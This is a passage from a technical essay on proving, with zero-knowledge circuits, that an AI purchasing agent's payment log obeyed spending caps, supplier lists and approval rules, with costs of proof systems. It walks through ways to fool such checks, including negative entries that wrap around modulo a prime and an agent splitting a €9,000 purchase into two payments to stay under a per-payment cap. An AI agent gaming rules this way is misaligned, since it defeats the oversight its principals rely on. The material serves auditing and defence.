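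The verifier should take the public values from sources it already trusts: the log's root from where it was published, the limits from the contract, and the supplier root from its own copy of the list. *ERC-8366*, an August 2026 draft standard for payments by agents on the Ethereum blockchain, requires the checking software to assemble these values itself. If the prover supplied them, the software would have to compare each one with the correct value, and one missed comparison might let an operator prove that it had obeyed a cap of its own choosing.

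### Time limits, approvals and blocklists

Suppose the contract also limits spending to €50,000 in any 24 hours. A limit per calendar day would be easier to check, but the agent could then spend €50,000 at 23:50 and another €50,000 at 00:10. Comparing every pair of payments to see which fall within 24 hours of each other would take 499,500 comparisons. Running totals need far fewer. Let Tᵢ be the sum of the first i amounts. For each payment i, the operator names an earlier entry k, and the circuit checks two things:

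```
t_k ≤ t_i − 86,400 seconds
T_i − T_k ≤ 5,000,000
```

If payment 412 went out at 15:00 on 13 March, the operator might name entry 371, from 14:20 the day before. T₄₁₂ − T₃₇₁ is then the sum of payments 372 to 412. The operator gains nothing by naming an older entry, which only adds payments to the sum. The circuit must also check that the times never decrease from one entry to the next. Otherwise, the operator could list a recent payment before the named entry and leave it out of the sum. For payments on 1 March, the circuit also needs the last day of February's log.

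The rule "approval precedes payment" concerns the order of log entries. Suppose a manager must approve every payment above €2,000, and the log records each approval as a separate entry. For each payment i above the threshold, the operator names an approval j with j < i and the same payee and amount. No two payments may use the same approval. The circuit must also check the manager's signature, because the operator could write "approved" itself. In the online discussion of *ERC-8366*, its developers accept a reviewer's signature over the payee, the amount and the payment's one-time number, but not a bare "approved" flag from the prover.

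The operator assigns the entry numbers, so until it publishes that day's root, it can insert a late approval ahead of the payment if the manager cooperates. If the approval is in Monday's root and the payment first appears in Tuesday's, the operator cannot have done this.

A firm may also have to show that it paid nobody on a blocklist, such as a sanctions list. A Merkle tree makes it easy to prove that an account is on a list, but proving that it is absent requires the list to be sorted. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for private transfers between blockchains. Suppose the blocklist contains accounts 104, 118, 131 and 160, and the agent paid account 123. The operator proves that 118 and 131 are neighbours on the list and that 118 < 123 < 131, so 123 cannot be on it. The circuit keeps all three numbers hidden. The list needs an artificial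 lowest and highest entry so that every payee falls between two neighbours, and the verifier must trust that whoever published the root sorted the list. A tree for a million accounts needs 20 levels.

### Why every amount needs a range check

The condition 0 ≤ aᵢ is needed even though nobody makes a negative payment, because without it the operator can hide spending. Circuits calculate modulo a large prime p, just as the Schnorr example did modulo 23. In Circom, a widely used language for writing circuits, p has 77 digits by default. Numbers wrap around at p, so −1 is the same number as p − 1, as zkSecurity's *Common Circom Pitfalls and How to Dodge Them, Part 2* explains.

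Suppose the agent spent €460,000, which is €60,000 over the monthly limit. The operator adds a false entry 1,001 with an amount of minus €70,000:

```
1,000 real payments            46,000,000
false entry 1,001         p −   7,000,000
sum                       p +  39,000,000,  which is 39,000,000 modulo p
```

The circuit computes a total of €390,000, and the month passes.

The usual comparison for enforcing the €5,000 cap can also miss the false entry, even though p − 7,000,000 is an enormous number. Circom's standard library has a component called LessThan, which checks whether a is less than b by computing a − b + 2ⁿ, writing the result in binary and reading the digit worth 2ⁿ. If that digit is 0, a counts as smaller. For n = 32, a = −7,000,000 and b = 500,001, the result is 4,294,967,296 − 7,500,001 = 4,287,467,295. This is below 2³², so the digit is 0 and the false entry passes as a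 payment of at most €5,000. According to *zkFuzz* (2025), LessThan relies on both inputs fitting into n binary digits but does not check that they do. *zkFuzz* gives the example of a published circuit for e-mail addresses that should reject character codes above 255 but can accept far larger numbers for the same reason.

A range check prevents both errors. The circuit requires the operator to write each amount with 19 binary digits, b₀ to b₁₈:

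```
b_k × (b_k − 1) = 0                                  for k = 0, ..., 18
b_0 + 2·b_1 + 4·b_2 + ... + 262,144·b_18 = a_i
```

Nineteen binary digits can represent numbers only up to 524,287, while p − 7,000,000 needs 254 digits, so no choice of 19 digits can make the false entry pass. The circuit then applies the same check to 500,000 − aᵢ, which would wrap around to a huge number if the payment exceeded the cap. With 1,000 checked amounts, the sum is at most 500 million, far too small to wrap around. A final check, with 26 digits, shows that 40,000,000 minus the sum is not negative.

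Both checks are also necessary in Gopalakrishna's design, which uses 32 binary digits for each. A payment of −€70,000 under a €5,000 cap is €75,000 below the cap, which fits in 32 binary digits, so the payment would pass a check on the distance alone. The verifier itself computes the commitment to the distance by subtracting the commitment to the amount from the public cap, so the prover cannot substitute an unrelated number.

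Cryptocurrency developers met this problem when they began hiding amounts in commitments, because a payer could balance a large amount with a negative one. Poelstra's *Bulletproofs* describes a range proof as a proof that amounts are too small to overflow. The 2018 paper *Bulletproofs*, by Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, notes that Provisions relies on range proofs to keep negative balances out of an exchange's accounts. OpenZeppelin's *A Developer’s Guide to Building Safe Noir Circuits* warns users of Noir, another circuit language, that a check such as x + y = z can wrongly pass if the sum wraps around. *SoK* (2024), a survey of flaws in systems that use zk-SNARKs, recommends adding missing constraints, especially range checks.

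Programmers must also make the circuit enforce the result of a comparison. Circom's IsEqual component outputs 1 if two numbers are equal and 0 if they are not, but it does not require them to be equal. In an example from zkSecurity, a programmer wants to require that x equals y but forgets to require that the component's output be 1. The circuit then accepts x = 42 and y = 24. A purchasing circuit with this mistake would compare every payment with the cap but accept even those above it.

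### Translating logic into polynomials

Rules often combine conditions with "and", "or" and "for every". In June 2026 the computer scientist Murdoch Gabbay set out a compact way to turn such rules into polynomials, in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*. A polynomial here is an expression that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Zero stands for true and any positive number for false:

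| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| s equals t | (s − t)² |
| A and B | A + B |
| A or B | A × B |
| A for every entry | the sum of A over all entries |
| a number lies in a range | 0 if it does, 1 if it doesn't |

The squared difference between two numbers is zero only if the numbers are equal. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, and a product is zero if at least one factor is. Squaring is essential for "and", which is expressed as a sum, because without it two broken conditions with values 3 and −3 would add up to zero, which counts as "true".

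Take a small rule: the payee must be supplier 12 or supplier 57, and the amount must be at most €5,000. With x for the payee and r for the range check on the amount, the rule becomes

```
V = (x − 12)² × (x − 57)² + r
```

| Payment | V | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 to supplier 57 | 45² × 0² + 0 = 0 | obeyed |
| €4,000 to supplier 58 | 46² × 1² + 0 = 2,116 | broken |
| €9,000 to supplier 57 | 45² × 0² + 1 = 1 | broken |

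To cover the whole month, one adds up V for all 1,000 payments and proves that the total is zero.

This works with ordinary numbers but not directly modulo a prime, where nonzero squares can add up to zero. For example, 1² + 2² = 5, which is zero modulo 5. Gabbay suggests proof systems that work with integers, such as Zinc, and expects practical compilers to use encodings adapted to the proof system. In an ordinary circuit, the programmer can avoid the problem by requiring each condition to be zero separately instead of adding them up.

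Gabbay also shows how to handle calculations that take several steps. To prove that 2² = 4, the prover fills in a table with a column for each step (2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4), and each later column gives the position of the step it builds on. A table with only the last column has the correct answer but fails because it refers to a step that isn't in the table. The 24-hour limit works the same way if the operator names entry k for each payment and the circuit only checks that choice.

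### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Gabbay stresses that a certificate proves only that the data satisfy the formal rule, not that the rule is the right one or that the compiler translated it correctly. Gabbay uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between the formal rule and what people require, and says that mathematics and cryptography alone cannot close it.

An agent can exploit the gap simply by splitting a purchase. Suppose it wants a €9,000 machine and pays the approved supplier €4,500 on Monday and €4,500 on Tuesday. Neither payment exceeds €5,000, so the operator can give a valid proof that the agent obeyed all three rules, even though the client probably wanted to cap each purchase rather than each bank transfer.

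The client could add a limit of €5,000 per supplier in any seven days, using the same running-total method as the 24-hour limit but with a separate total for each supplier. This would also forbid orders that may be reasonable, such as €3,000 of paper and €3,000 of toner from one supplier in the same week. A cap per order number avoids this, but the operator could give the machine two order numbers. The supplier could sign the order number and the full price, but then the client has to trust the supplier. The client must choose between these imperfect rules before the month begins. *ERC-8366* warns owners that the formal policy, not the task they described in words, is "the entire enforcement boundary".

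A mistake in translation is harder to notice. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), another Ethereum draft, points out that a program that consistently applies the wrong rule produces valid proofs every time. The client and the operator could reduce this risk by agreeing on test logs in advance. The circuit should accept a payment of exactly €5,000.00 and reject €5,000.01, a negative amount, and a payee whose account number differs by one digit.

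### Secret rules

The three purchasing rules can be public, since the client and the operator both know them. Sometimes a rule is sensitive. A seller who knew the agent's price cap could charge that price, so *ERC-8366* allows the owner to keep the cap hidden. Fatonie and colleagues consider fraud rules, which a card company keeps from cardholders and merchants because anyone who read them could evade them. Their design hides the rules and leaves the permitted payments public, the reverse of the purchasing case.

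Whoever uses a secret rule must commit to it before the agent acts. Otherwise, the operator could wait until the agent had paid €9,000, choose a secret cap of €10,000, and prove that the payment was within the cap. The purchasing agent's operator could publish the commitment before 1 March, in the same place as the log's roots. It also has to add a salt to the commitment, because a cap in whole euros up to €10,000 has only 10,000 possible values, and someone could try them all. A commitment to a secret supplier list needs a salt too.

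Fatonie and colleagues commit to the rules with a plain hash and require a salt only if the rules are easy to guess. An auditor who later receives the rules, and the salt if there is one, can recompute the hash and confirm that these were the rules in force. Someone has to do this, because even a ruleset that allows everything produces valid proofs. The draft therefore encourages whoever sets the rules to publish who can demand to see them, on what grounds and how quickly. In the purchasing case, an insurer could accept a proof about a hidden cap if the client, who has read the contract, confirms that the commitment matches it.

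Secret rules can also leak through a program that gives only correct answers. Fatonie and colleagues describe one whose outputs or error messages depend on which rule applied, so an observer could gradually work out the structure of the rules. They are least confident about proving time, which can vary with the rules and which the proof doesn't cover.

### Versions and mid-month changes

If the programmer writes the €5,000 cap into the circuit as a constant, every change of the cap requires a new circuit and a new verification key, the public data that a verifier needs to check proofs for that circuit. Making the limits and the supplier root public inputs is simpler, because a new cap then changes only a number. Fatonie and colleagues propose a fixed program that reads the entire ruleset as hidden data, so the key stays the same even if the type of rule changes, but the proof takes more computation.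 By early August 2026 they had not demonstrated this. Their working circuit checked only whether an item was on an allowed list, and that check was built into the circuit.

Every rule should have a version number, and the proof should include it. Gabbay's certificates also identify the version of the compiler and the verification key. *ERC-8366* recommends putting the circuit's version inside the commitment to the policy, so that nobody can use a proof from a retired circuit. Old versions must also remain available. Fatonie and colleagues forbid overwriting them, because old proofs would still verify but an auditor could no longer tell which rules they refer to.

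Suppose the client lowers the cap from €5,000 to €4,000, starting on 16 March. On the evening of 15 March, the operator signed a root together with the number of entries, say 495. The statement then applies the €5,000 cap to entries 1 to 495 and the €4,000 cap to the rest. Using the signed count is safer than relying on the times in the entries, because the operator writes those times itself.

Lists change more often than caps. Li and colleagues make the blocklist's root a public input, so each proof refers to the list as it stood at the time of the transaction, and a later addition does not turn an old payment into a violation. A month-end statement for March needs every supplier-list root that was valid that month, with the range of entries each one covers. The contract should also specify what happens just after a change. Under the draft by Fatonie and colleagues, an old version remains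 acceptable for a set period because the current version takes time to reach other blockchains. During that period, the agent can still use a permission that the new version removes, so stopping it immediately requires revoking the whole ruleset.

Lowering the monthly total partway through the month can also make it impossible for the operator to comply, for example if the client cuts it to €300,000 on 16 March when the agent has already spent €310,000. The parties could instead set a separate limit for the remaining days.

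### Refunds and currencies

Refunds would be negative amounts, which the range check excludes. The safest solution is to keep all amounts positive and add a field that marks each entry as a payment or a refund. The circuit then sums payments and refunds separately. It should also require each refund to name an earlier payment to the same supplier, and check that the total refunded for a payment never exceeds it. Otherwise, the operator could hide a €60,000 overspend with invented refunds, as it did with the negative entry.

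The contract must also specify whether a refund frees up budget. Suppose the agent spends €410,000 in March and gets €15,000 back. The gross total exceeds the limit, but the net total of €395,000 does not. With a net limit, the result may also depend on when the refund arrives. If the supplier returns the money on 2 April, March is still over the limit.

Payments in foreign currencies need an exchange rate from a source that the parties agree on in advance. The verifier can look up a published rate and use it as a public input. Since circuits have no fractions, the programmer multiplies instead of dividing. At a rate of €0.92 per dollar, written as 9,200 ten-thousandths, a payment of $5,400 gives

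```
540,000 × 9,200 = 4,968,000,000 ≤ 5,000,000,000 = 500,000 × 10,000
```

so it is within the €5,000 cap. The parties could also use the amount in euros that the bank actually debited. That amount includes the bank's fees, but it makes the log easier to compare with the bank statement.

A rate that the prover supplies without evidence cannot be trusted, because the operator could choose one that makes every payment look small. *ERC-8366* requires any value that the checking software cannot obtain from the payment, the blockchain or the registered policy to be a private input that the circuit authenticates. The draft's example is a merchant's price quote, which the circuit checks against the merchant's signing key.

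### What the answers give away

Since a verifier learns whatever the statement implies, one who chooses the statements can learn a great deal. Suppose the client may ask for a proof that the monthly total is at most any figure it likes. The real total is €312,450.17:

| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| At most €200,000? | no | €200,000.01 to €400,000 |
| At most €300,000? | no | €300,000.01 to €400,000 |
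| At most €350,000? | yes | €300,000.01 to €350,000 |
| At most €325,000? | yes | €300,000.01 to €325,000 |

Each answer halves the range of possible totals, so ten answers narrow it from €400,000 to about €391. There are 40,000,001 possible totals between €0 and €400,000, which is less than 2²⁶, so 26 answers are enough to find the total to the cent, even though each proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. Refusing to answer does little to protect the total, because the operator cannot prove a false statement and the client will take a refusal as a "no".

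If the client can also choose the suppliers, it can find the total for all 200 and then for 199 of them. The difference is what the agent paid the omitted supplier, and finding it takes at most 52 answers. A list with only one supplier would reveal the payee immediately.

The best defence is to fix the questions in advance. Gopalakrishna keeps the permitted predicates in a registry, each with a version, an owner and fixed parameters such as the cap. A governance team signs every entry, and the gateway checks the signature at publication and at each use. The registry protects the cap from a compromised agent and also stops a verifier from trying one threshold after another. For the purchasing agent, the contract could allow one statement per month, with the three limits written into it.

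Different verifiers can still combine their answers. If the operator proves to the client that it spent at most €400,000 but cannot prove to the insurer that it spent at most €350,000, the client and insurer together know that the total lies between those figures. To limit this, the operator could prove the same statement to everyone, or cap the total number of questions that all verifiers can ask about a month. It can also prove compliance with all the rules in one statement, so that a failure doesn't reveal which rule the agent broke.

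The proof also reveals the number of payments. To hide this, the operator could pad the log with dummy €0 entries to a fixed size, such as 1,024 entries, and publish only that size. The circuit would then have to check the number of real payments against the bank's count. Proving each payment separately reveals more. Gopalakrishna notes that an observer can see who requested which check and when, and that a burst of order-limit checks suggests heavy trading. Padding and batching could hide some of this, but Gopalakrishna did not evaluate them.

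### Which rules can become circuits

Gopalakrishna thinks ranges, thresholds, list membership and combinations of these can express a meaningful part of company policy. But a rule that messages must be appropriate for a client can't be reduced to arithmetic. If a person or a language model judges whether a message is appropriate, a system can record the input and the answer, but it can't prove that the answer was right.

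| Type of rule | Example | What the circuit checks | What the verifier must settle or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | At most €5,000 per payment, or €50,000 in any 24 hours | Range checks and sums | That the log is complete and its amounts are true |
| List | Only approved suppliers, or nobody on a blocklist | A path in the list's tree, or two sorted neighbours | Who maintains the list, and which version applies |
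| Order | A manager approves before the agent pays | Entry numbers, matching details and the manager's signature | That the entry numbers reflect the real order |
| Dependent on outside facts | At most €5,000 at the day's exchange rate, or payment only after delivery | The agreed rate, or a signed delivery note | That the source of the fact is accurate |
| Dependent on judgement | Sensible purchases only | At most, that a named reviewer signed an approval | That the reviewer judged well |

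## Choosing a proof system and estimating its cost

Once the rules are written as a circuit, the operator must choose a system to generate proofs from it. Computing the proofs for the purchasing agent's 1,000 payments costs between a few cents and a few euros a month, so price hardly matters. The choice depends more on how often the rules change, who must take part in a setup, and how many years the proof must remain convincing.

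### Range proofs for a single limit

Proving that one payment stayed within a limit requires only a range proof. Gopalakrishna timed two kinds of range proof, the digit-by-digit method described earlier, written in Python, and Bulletproofs, written in Rust. Both ran on a single virtual core of a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor with 4 GB of memory.

| Binary digits | Bulletproofs: size | Proving | Checking | Digit by digit: size | Proving | Checking |
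|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms | 7.1 KB | 191 ms | 194 ms |
| 16 | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.62 ms | 14.1 KB | 362 ms | 376 ms |
| 32 | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| 64 | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms | 56.5 KB | 1.45 s | 1.50 s |

Doubling the number of digits doubles the length of a digit-by-digit proof but adds only 64 bytes to a Bulletproof, because the Bulletproofs prover repeatedly folds its list of digits in half and sends two 32-byte values each time. The programming languages account for some of the difference in speed but none of the difference in size.

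The table gives the time to prove one range statement. Checking a payment against a cap requires two, one for the amount and one for the cap minus the amount. Proving both probably takes about 12 milliseconds, which is still fast enough to do before each payment.

Bulletproofs can also combine many statements into one proof. In Gopalakrishna's test, a combined proof for 16 statements of 64 digits each was 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for 16 separate proofs. Checking it took 13.7 milliseconds instead of 28.5. Making it took 173 milliseconds, about as long as making the separate proofs.

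Suppose each log entry contains a Pedersen commitment to its amount. The month's 1,000 payments then need 2,000 range statements, which by these figures would take about 12 seconds to prove on the same core. A proof covering n digits in total takes 32 × (9 + 2 log₂ n) bytes, so a combined proof, padded to 2,048 statements of 32 digits, would take 1,312 bytes. The client adds up the commitments and checks one more range proof for the monthly total. The client can rebuild the log's tree from the commitments with ordinary software, so the proof contains no hashing. This method covers only the two rules about amounts, not the supplier list.

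### Systems for whole circuits

Proving that a hidden payee is on the supplier list normally involves hashes, which make the circuit much larger. Bulletproofs can handle general circuits, but the verifier's work grows in proportion to the circuit's size. In a comparison on a rule with only 73 constraints, *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) found that a Bulletproof took about 1.5 seconds to check.

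The main systems for large circuits share one idea. The prover turns all the constraints into an equation between polynomials that holds everywhere only if the hidden values satisfy every constraint. Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d points. If the degree is around four million (2²²) and the verifier tests the equation at one random point out of 2²⁵⁴, a false equation passes with a chance of about 1 in 2²³². The prover must not know the point before it fixes its polynomials, and each family ensures this differently:

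- In Groth16, the setup picks the point and publishes it only in disguise, as multiples of a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The prover can calculate with these multiples without learning the secret. They also encode the circuit, so each new circuit needs a new setup.
- In PLONK, the setup publishes only disguised powers of the secret point. One setup therefore works for every circuit up to a certain size.
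- In a STARK, there is no secret. The prover evaluates its polynomials at many points and commits to the results in a Merkle tree. The hash of the root then determines which results it must reveal. The revealed results and their Merkle paths make the proof long.

The difference between Groth16 and PLONK matters when the rules change. Changing the cap only changes a public input, but adding a 24-hour limit requires a new circuit. With Groth16, the client and the insurer would then have to take part in another setup. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) calls this impractical for typical large-scale applications, but notes that Groth16 has smaller proofs and shorter proving times.

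*ShadowPath* (2026) measured Groth16 and PLONK on a desktop computer, using a circuit that privately checks whether a digital credential is still valid. Proving took 2.1 seconds with Groth16 and 25.6 seconds with PLONK. Checking took 7.6 and 9.6 milliseconds, and the proofs were 484 and 1,352 bytes, respectively. An operator with a whole night to compute its month-end proof can easily accept a twelvefold slowdown to avoid Groth16's repeated setups.

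STARK proofs are much larger than Groth16 proofs. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) measured 68,564 bytes for the STARK and 384 bytes for Groth16 on all four machines it tested. The difference matters on a blockchain, where every byte costs money, but either proof is small enough to e-mail to a client.

The ranges in the next table also draw on three 2026 sources: *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh), *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, and *Benchmarks Report*. *Benchmarks Report* compared 15 systems on an Apple M1 with eight cores and 16 GB of memory.

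| Family | Trusted setup | Proof size | Checking time | Security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | None | About 0.5 to 1 KB for small statements | Grows in proportion to the circuit | Elliptic curves |
| Groth16 | One per circuit | 128 bytes to 1 KB | About 8 ms for any circuit | Elliptic curves |
| PLONK-type systems | One for many circuits, or none with Halo2's original design | 0.5 to 16 KB | 10 to 220 ms in the tests | Usually elliptic curves |
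| STARKs | None | 50 to 100 KB | Grows slowly with the circuit | Hash functions |
| zkVMs | Usually none | 64 KB to 12 MB | 1 ms to 6.6 s | Mostly hash functions |

A proof system for a private log must be private and secure as well as fast. Seven of the 15 systems in *Benchmarks Report* prove that a computation is correct but do not hide its data, so they would be useless for a private log. Six of the systems have a security level of 96 to 100 bits instead of the usual 128. At 100 bits, an attack takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

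### Counting the constraints

The size of the purchasing agent's circuit depends almost entirely on hashing. The log's tree has room for 1,024 entries, so rebuilding it takes 1,024 hashes for the entries and 1,023 for the inner nodes. Checking each payee against the supplier tree takes eight hashes, or 8,000 for the month. The amounts need 2 × 19 bits per payment and 26 more for the total.

The number of constraints needed to prove one hash depends heavily on the hash function. SHA-256 operates on individual bits, and an ordinary circuit, which calculates modulo a large prime, needs separate constraints for each bit. Poseidon, a hash function published in 2019, works directly with numbers modulo the prime. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* gives about 250 constraints per hash for Poseidon and 25,000 for SHA-256.

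| Part of the circuit | Number | Constraints with Poseidon | Constraints with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes for the log's tree | 2,047 | 511,750 | 51,175,000 |
| Hashes for the supplier checks | 8,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000,000 |
| Binary digits of the amounts | 38,026 | 38,026 | 38,026 |
| Total | | 2.55 million | 251 million |

The amount checks make up 1.5% of the circuit with Poseidon and 0.015% with SHA-256. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, and two 32-byte hashes with a marker and the standard padding fill two blocks. If the 25,000 constraints cover only one block, the SHA-256 total for the month doubles to about 500 million constraints.

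A short supplier list makes most of this hashing unnecessary. The circuit can load all 200 account numbers s₁ to s₂₀₀, hash them once to confirm that they match the supplier root, and then require for each payee x that

```
(x − s_1) × (x − s_2) × ... × (x − s_200) = 0
```

The product expresses "or", as in Gabbay's translation. It takes about 200 constraints per payment, compared with 2,000 for eight Poseidon hashes. Hashing the list adds about 64,000 constraints, but the whole circuit still shrinks from 2.55 million constraints to about 0.81 million. For lists of more than about 3,000 suppliers, the Merkle path needs fewer constraints.

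### From constraints to minutes and euros

The next table extrapolates from measured speeds to the month's 10,047 hashes, without the shortcut for the supplier list. It assumes two blocks per SHA-256 hash. The Groth16 speed is from *Benchmarking ZK-Friendly Hash Functions and SNARK Proving Systems for EVM-compatible Blockchains* (2024), and the three M1 speeds are from *Benchmarks Report*. *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation* (remix7531, 2026) tested the zkVM RISC Zero on a graphics card and on a laptop processor. Setty (2026) measured BinarySpartan, a new proof system, on the 12 performance cores of a MacBook Pro.

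| System and hash function | Hardware | Measured speed | Estimate for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16, Poseidon | Test machine of 2024 | 127 hashes within 4.5 s | 6 minutes |
| Plonky2, Poseidon | Apple M1 | One hash in 15.2 ms | 2.5 minutes |
| Binius, SHA-256 | Apple M1 | 33 blocks in 0.1 s | 1 minute |
| Ligetron (zkVM), SHA-256 | Apple M1 | 33 blocks in about 5 s | 50 minutes |
| RISC Zero (zkVM), SHA-256 | RTX 5090 graphics card | One signature check in 4.1 s | 20 to 40 seconds |
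| RISC Zero (zkVM), SHA-256 | Ryzen 8640U processor | One signature check in 14 min 17 s | 1 to 2.5 hours |
| BinarySpartan, SHA-256 | Apple M4 Max | 401,000 hashes per second | 0.05 seconds |

These estimates are rough, because they assume that time grows in proportion to the number of hashes. Scaling up a small test also multiplies its start-up time, which a larger proof incurs only once, so real times may be shorter. However, a larger proof can exhaust the machine's memory, and the operator would then have to split it. The RISC Zero estimates also assume that checking a signature in that test, which used SLH-DSA, takes roughly 2,000 short hashes, so that the month's log is five to ten times as much work as the test.

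If a suitable machine rents for €1 an hour, the six-minute Groth16 proof costs ten cents. The slowest zkVM estimate comes to €2.50.

Groth16 with SHA-256 is a poor choice. At the same speed per constraint, proving the month's log would take about ten hours, and storage would be a bigger problem. According to *Benchmarks Report*, the prover needs 592 MB of prepared data to prove a SHA-256 hash. Even if that figure is for the longest message tested, which was 2 KB or 33 blocks, the month's log would need at least 180 GB.

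### What a zkVM adds to the cost

With a zkVM, the programmer doesn't have to write the equations, but the proof must cover every step of the processor the zkVM imitates, which makes the work much larger. Rothblum, who helped design a rival type of system, puts the overhead of general-purpose zkVMs at 10,000 to 1,000,000 times the work of running the program normally. A laptop computes the month's hashes in a few milliseconds, so proving them would take between half a minute and an hour or more, in line with the estimates above.

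Proving time depends heavily on whether the zkVM has a shortcut for the hash function. RISC Zero used one for SHA-256 in remix7531's test. Miden, another zkVM, has a shortcut for elliptic curves and proves a signature check in 0.35 seconds on the M1, but it takes 35.6 seconds to prove a SHA-256 hash of 2 KB. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) also found a wide spread across 58 programs. RISC Zero took between half a second and 35 minutes per program, and SP1, a third zkVM, took between 0.4 seconds and 3.4 minutes.

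For a month-end proof, an hour of computing costs less than even one day of a specialist's time to write and test a circuit. Without a hand-written circuit, the operator can also change a rule by editing a few lines of code instead of redesigning equations. A hand-written circuit makes more sense when the operator needs thousands of proofs a day or needs the proofs to be small.

Renting fast hardware can expose the private log. *vApps* (2025) notes that zkVM proving often runs on clusters of graphics cards in the cloud. Whoever makes the proof needs the full log, so an operator that uses an outside proving service reveals every supplier and price to that service. The purchasing agent's log is small enough to prove on the operator's own computer. Even a phone can run a zkVM. *PQ provers for P2PKH outputs* reports that RISC Zero on an iPhone 14 Pro took about six minutes and 1.2 GB of memory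 to prove that someone owned some bitcoin.

### Poseidon or SHA-256

The operator must choose the log's hash function before the month begins, because the published roots cannot change afterwards. Until 2026, the advice was to use Poseidon for any log that someone would later prove things about, because it made the circuit a hundred times smaller.

New proof systems, such as BinarySpartan and Flock, have weakened that advice. They calculate with bits instead of numbers modulo a large prime, so proving the bit operations in SHA-256 takes little computation. Rothblum and two colleagues published Flock in June 2026. Ivezic reports in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (2026) that it proves 42,100 SHA-256 blocks per second on one core of an M4 Max. Flock's designers don't recommend it for production, and it handles only batches of one fixed circuit. It can already prove Merkle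 paths, but the purchasing agent's operator would also need to prove the sums and comparisons and confirm that the software hides the log.

Poseidon also has a shorter security record than SHA-256, which cryptographers have studied since 2001. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain's development, ran a programme of prizes and grants to test Poseidon. According to Ivezic, nobody has published a practical attack on the recommended full version, but researchers could not settle how much computation such an attack would take. The programme also found problems in the faster Poseidon2 that might require extra rounds of scrambling. In August 2026 a researcher at the foundation announced that it was abandoning Poseidon for use in Ethereum's base layer. In November its researchers settled on a single hash function that builds on one already used in Ethereum (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum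 Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*).

For a log that starts now, the operator could publish two roots each day, one made with Poseidon and one with SHA-256. The Poseidon root allows proofs that need little computation and work with established tools, and the SHA-256 root stays reliable if someone breaks Poseidon. However, the client must make sure that both roots come from the same log. A proof that covers both trees guarantees this but brings back some of the computation needed to prove SHA-256 hashes. Spot checks, in which the operator opens a few random entries in both trees, need less computation but might miss a single altered payment.

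### A million payments, or a log that never ends

Suppose a large company's agents make a million payments a month, under a monthly limit raised to €400 million. One circuit for all the payments would be too big for most machines, but the operator can divide the log into 1,000 batches of 1,000 payments. With the supplier shortcut, a Groth16 proof of one batch takes about two minutes at the 2024 speed, so all the batches take about 33 hours on one machine, or a little over three hours on ten.

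The batch proofs must also establish the overall total without revealing the total of each batch. Each proof can output a salted hash of its batch's total, and a final proof opens the 1,000 hashes and adds up the totals. With Poseidon, the final proof needs about 250,000 constraints and takes well under a minute to generate. The client receives about 256 KB of proofs and needs about eight seconds to check them.

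With STARKs of 70 KB each, the 1,000 batch proofs would take up 70 MB. Recursion reduces them to one. The operator writes the verifier's checks as a circuit, then proves that it knows two proofs the verifier would accept and that a given value is the salted hash of their combined total. Joining all the proofs in pairs takes 999 such steps over ten rounds. Each step adds work for the operator, but the client checks only the last proof.

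Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh describe some systems that do most of the proving with STARKs, then use a short SNARK to prove that the final STARK is valid. This gives a small proof without a separate Groth16 setup for every program. But if the outer SNARK's security depends on elliptic curves, so does the security of the combined proof, because a forger needs to attack only the outer proof.

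An operator can use recursion to cover a continuous log. Each evening, the operator proves that yesterday's proof was valid, that today's entries extend yesterday's log, and that today's payments and the running totals obey the rules. The newest proof then covers the entire history, but the work of producing it depends only on that day's payments.

Folding reduces the computation needed for the daily step. The operator uses random weights to merge today's constraints with those accumulated so far, instead of checking a complete proof inside the circuit. If either set is false, the merged set is almost certainly false too. The operator makes a full proof only when someone asks for one. Researchers are still actively working on folding. In an episode of the podcast Zero Knowledge, the cryptographer Benedikt Bünz discusses it alongside newer hash-based systems called Arc and Warp.

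The purchasing agent needs none of this, because even if its operator made a new proof every evening covering the month so far, the last and longest proof would take six minutes.

### How long a proof stays convincing

Bulletproofs, Groth16 and most PLONK-type systems are sound only if nobody can recover a secret number x from the curve points G and xG. A large quantum computer could do this. With Groth16 or PLONK, doing it once would be enough to forge any number of proofs, because the setup's public file contains the secret number in this form. Someone who had kept a copy of that number after the setup could do the same.

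Hash functions are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. Ivezic explains that a quantum computer would reduce the work of finding an input for a given n-bit hash from 2ⁿ steps to about 2^(n/2), which for SHA-256 is still 2¹²⁸. Eleven of the 15 systems in *Benchmarks Report* rely on hashes. Of those, only ProveKit and Ligetron also hide the data and reach 128 bits of security.

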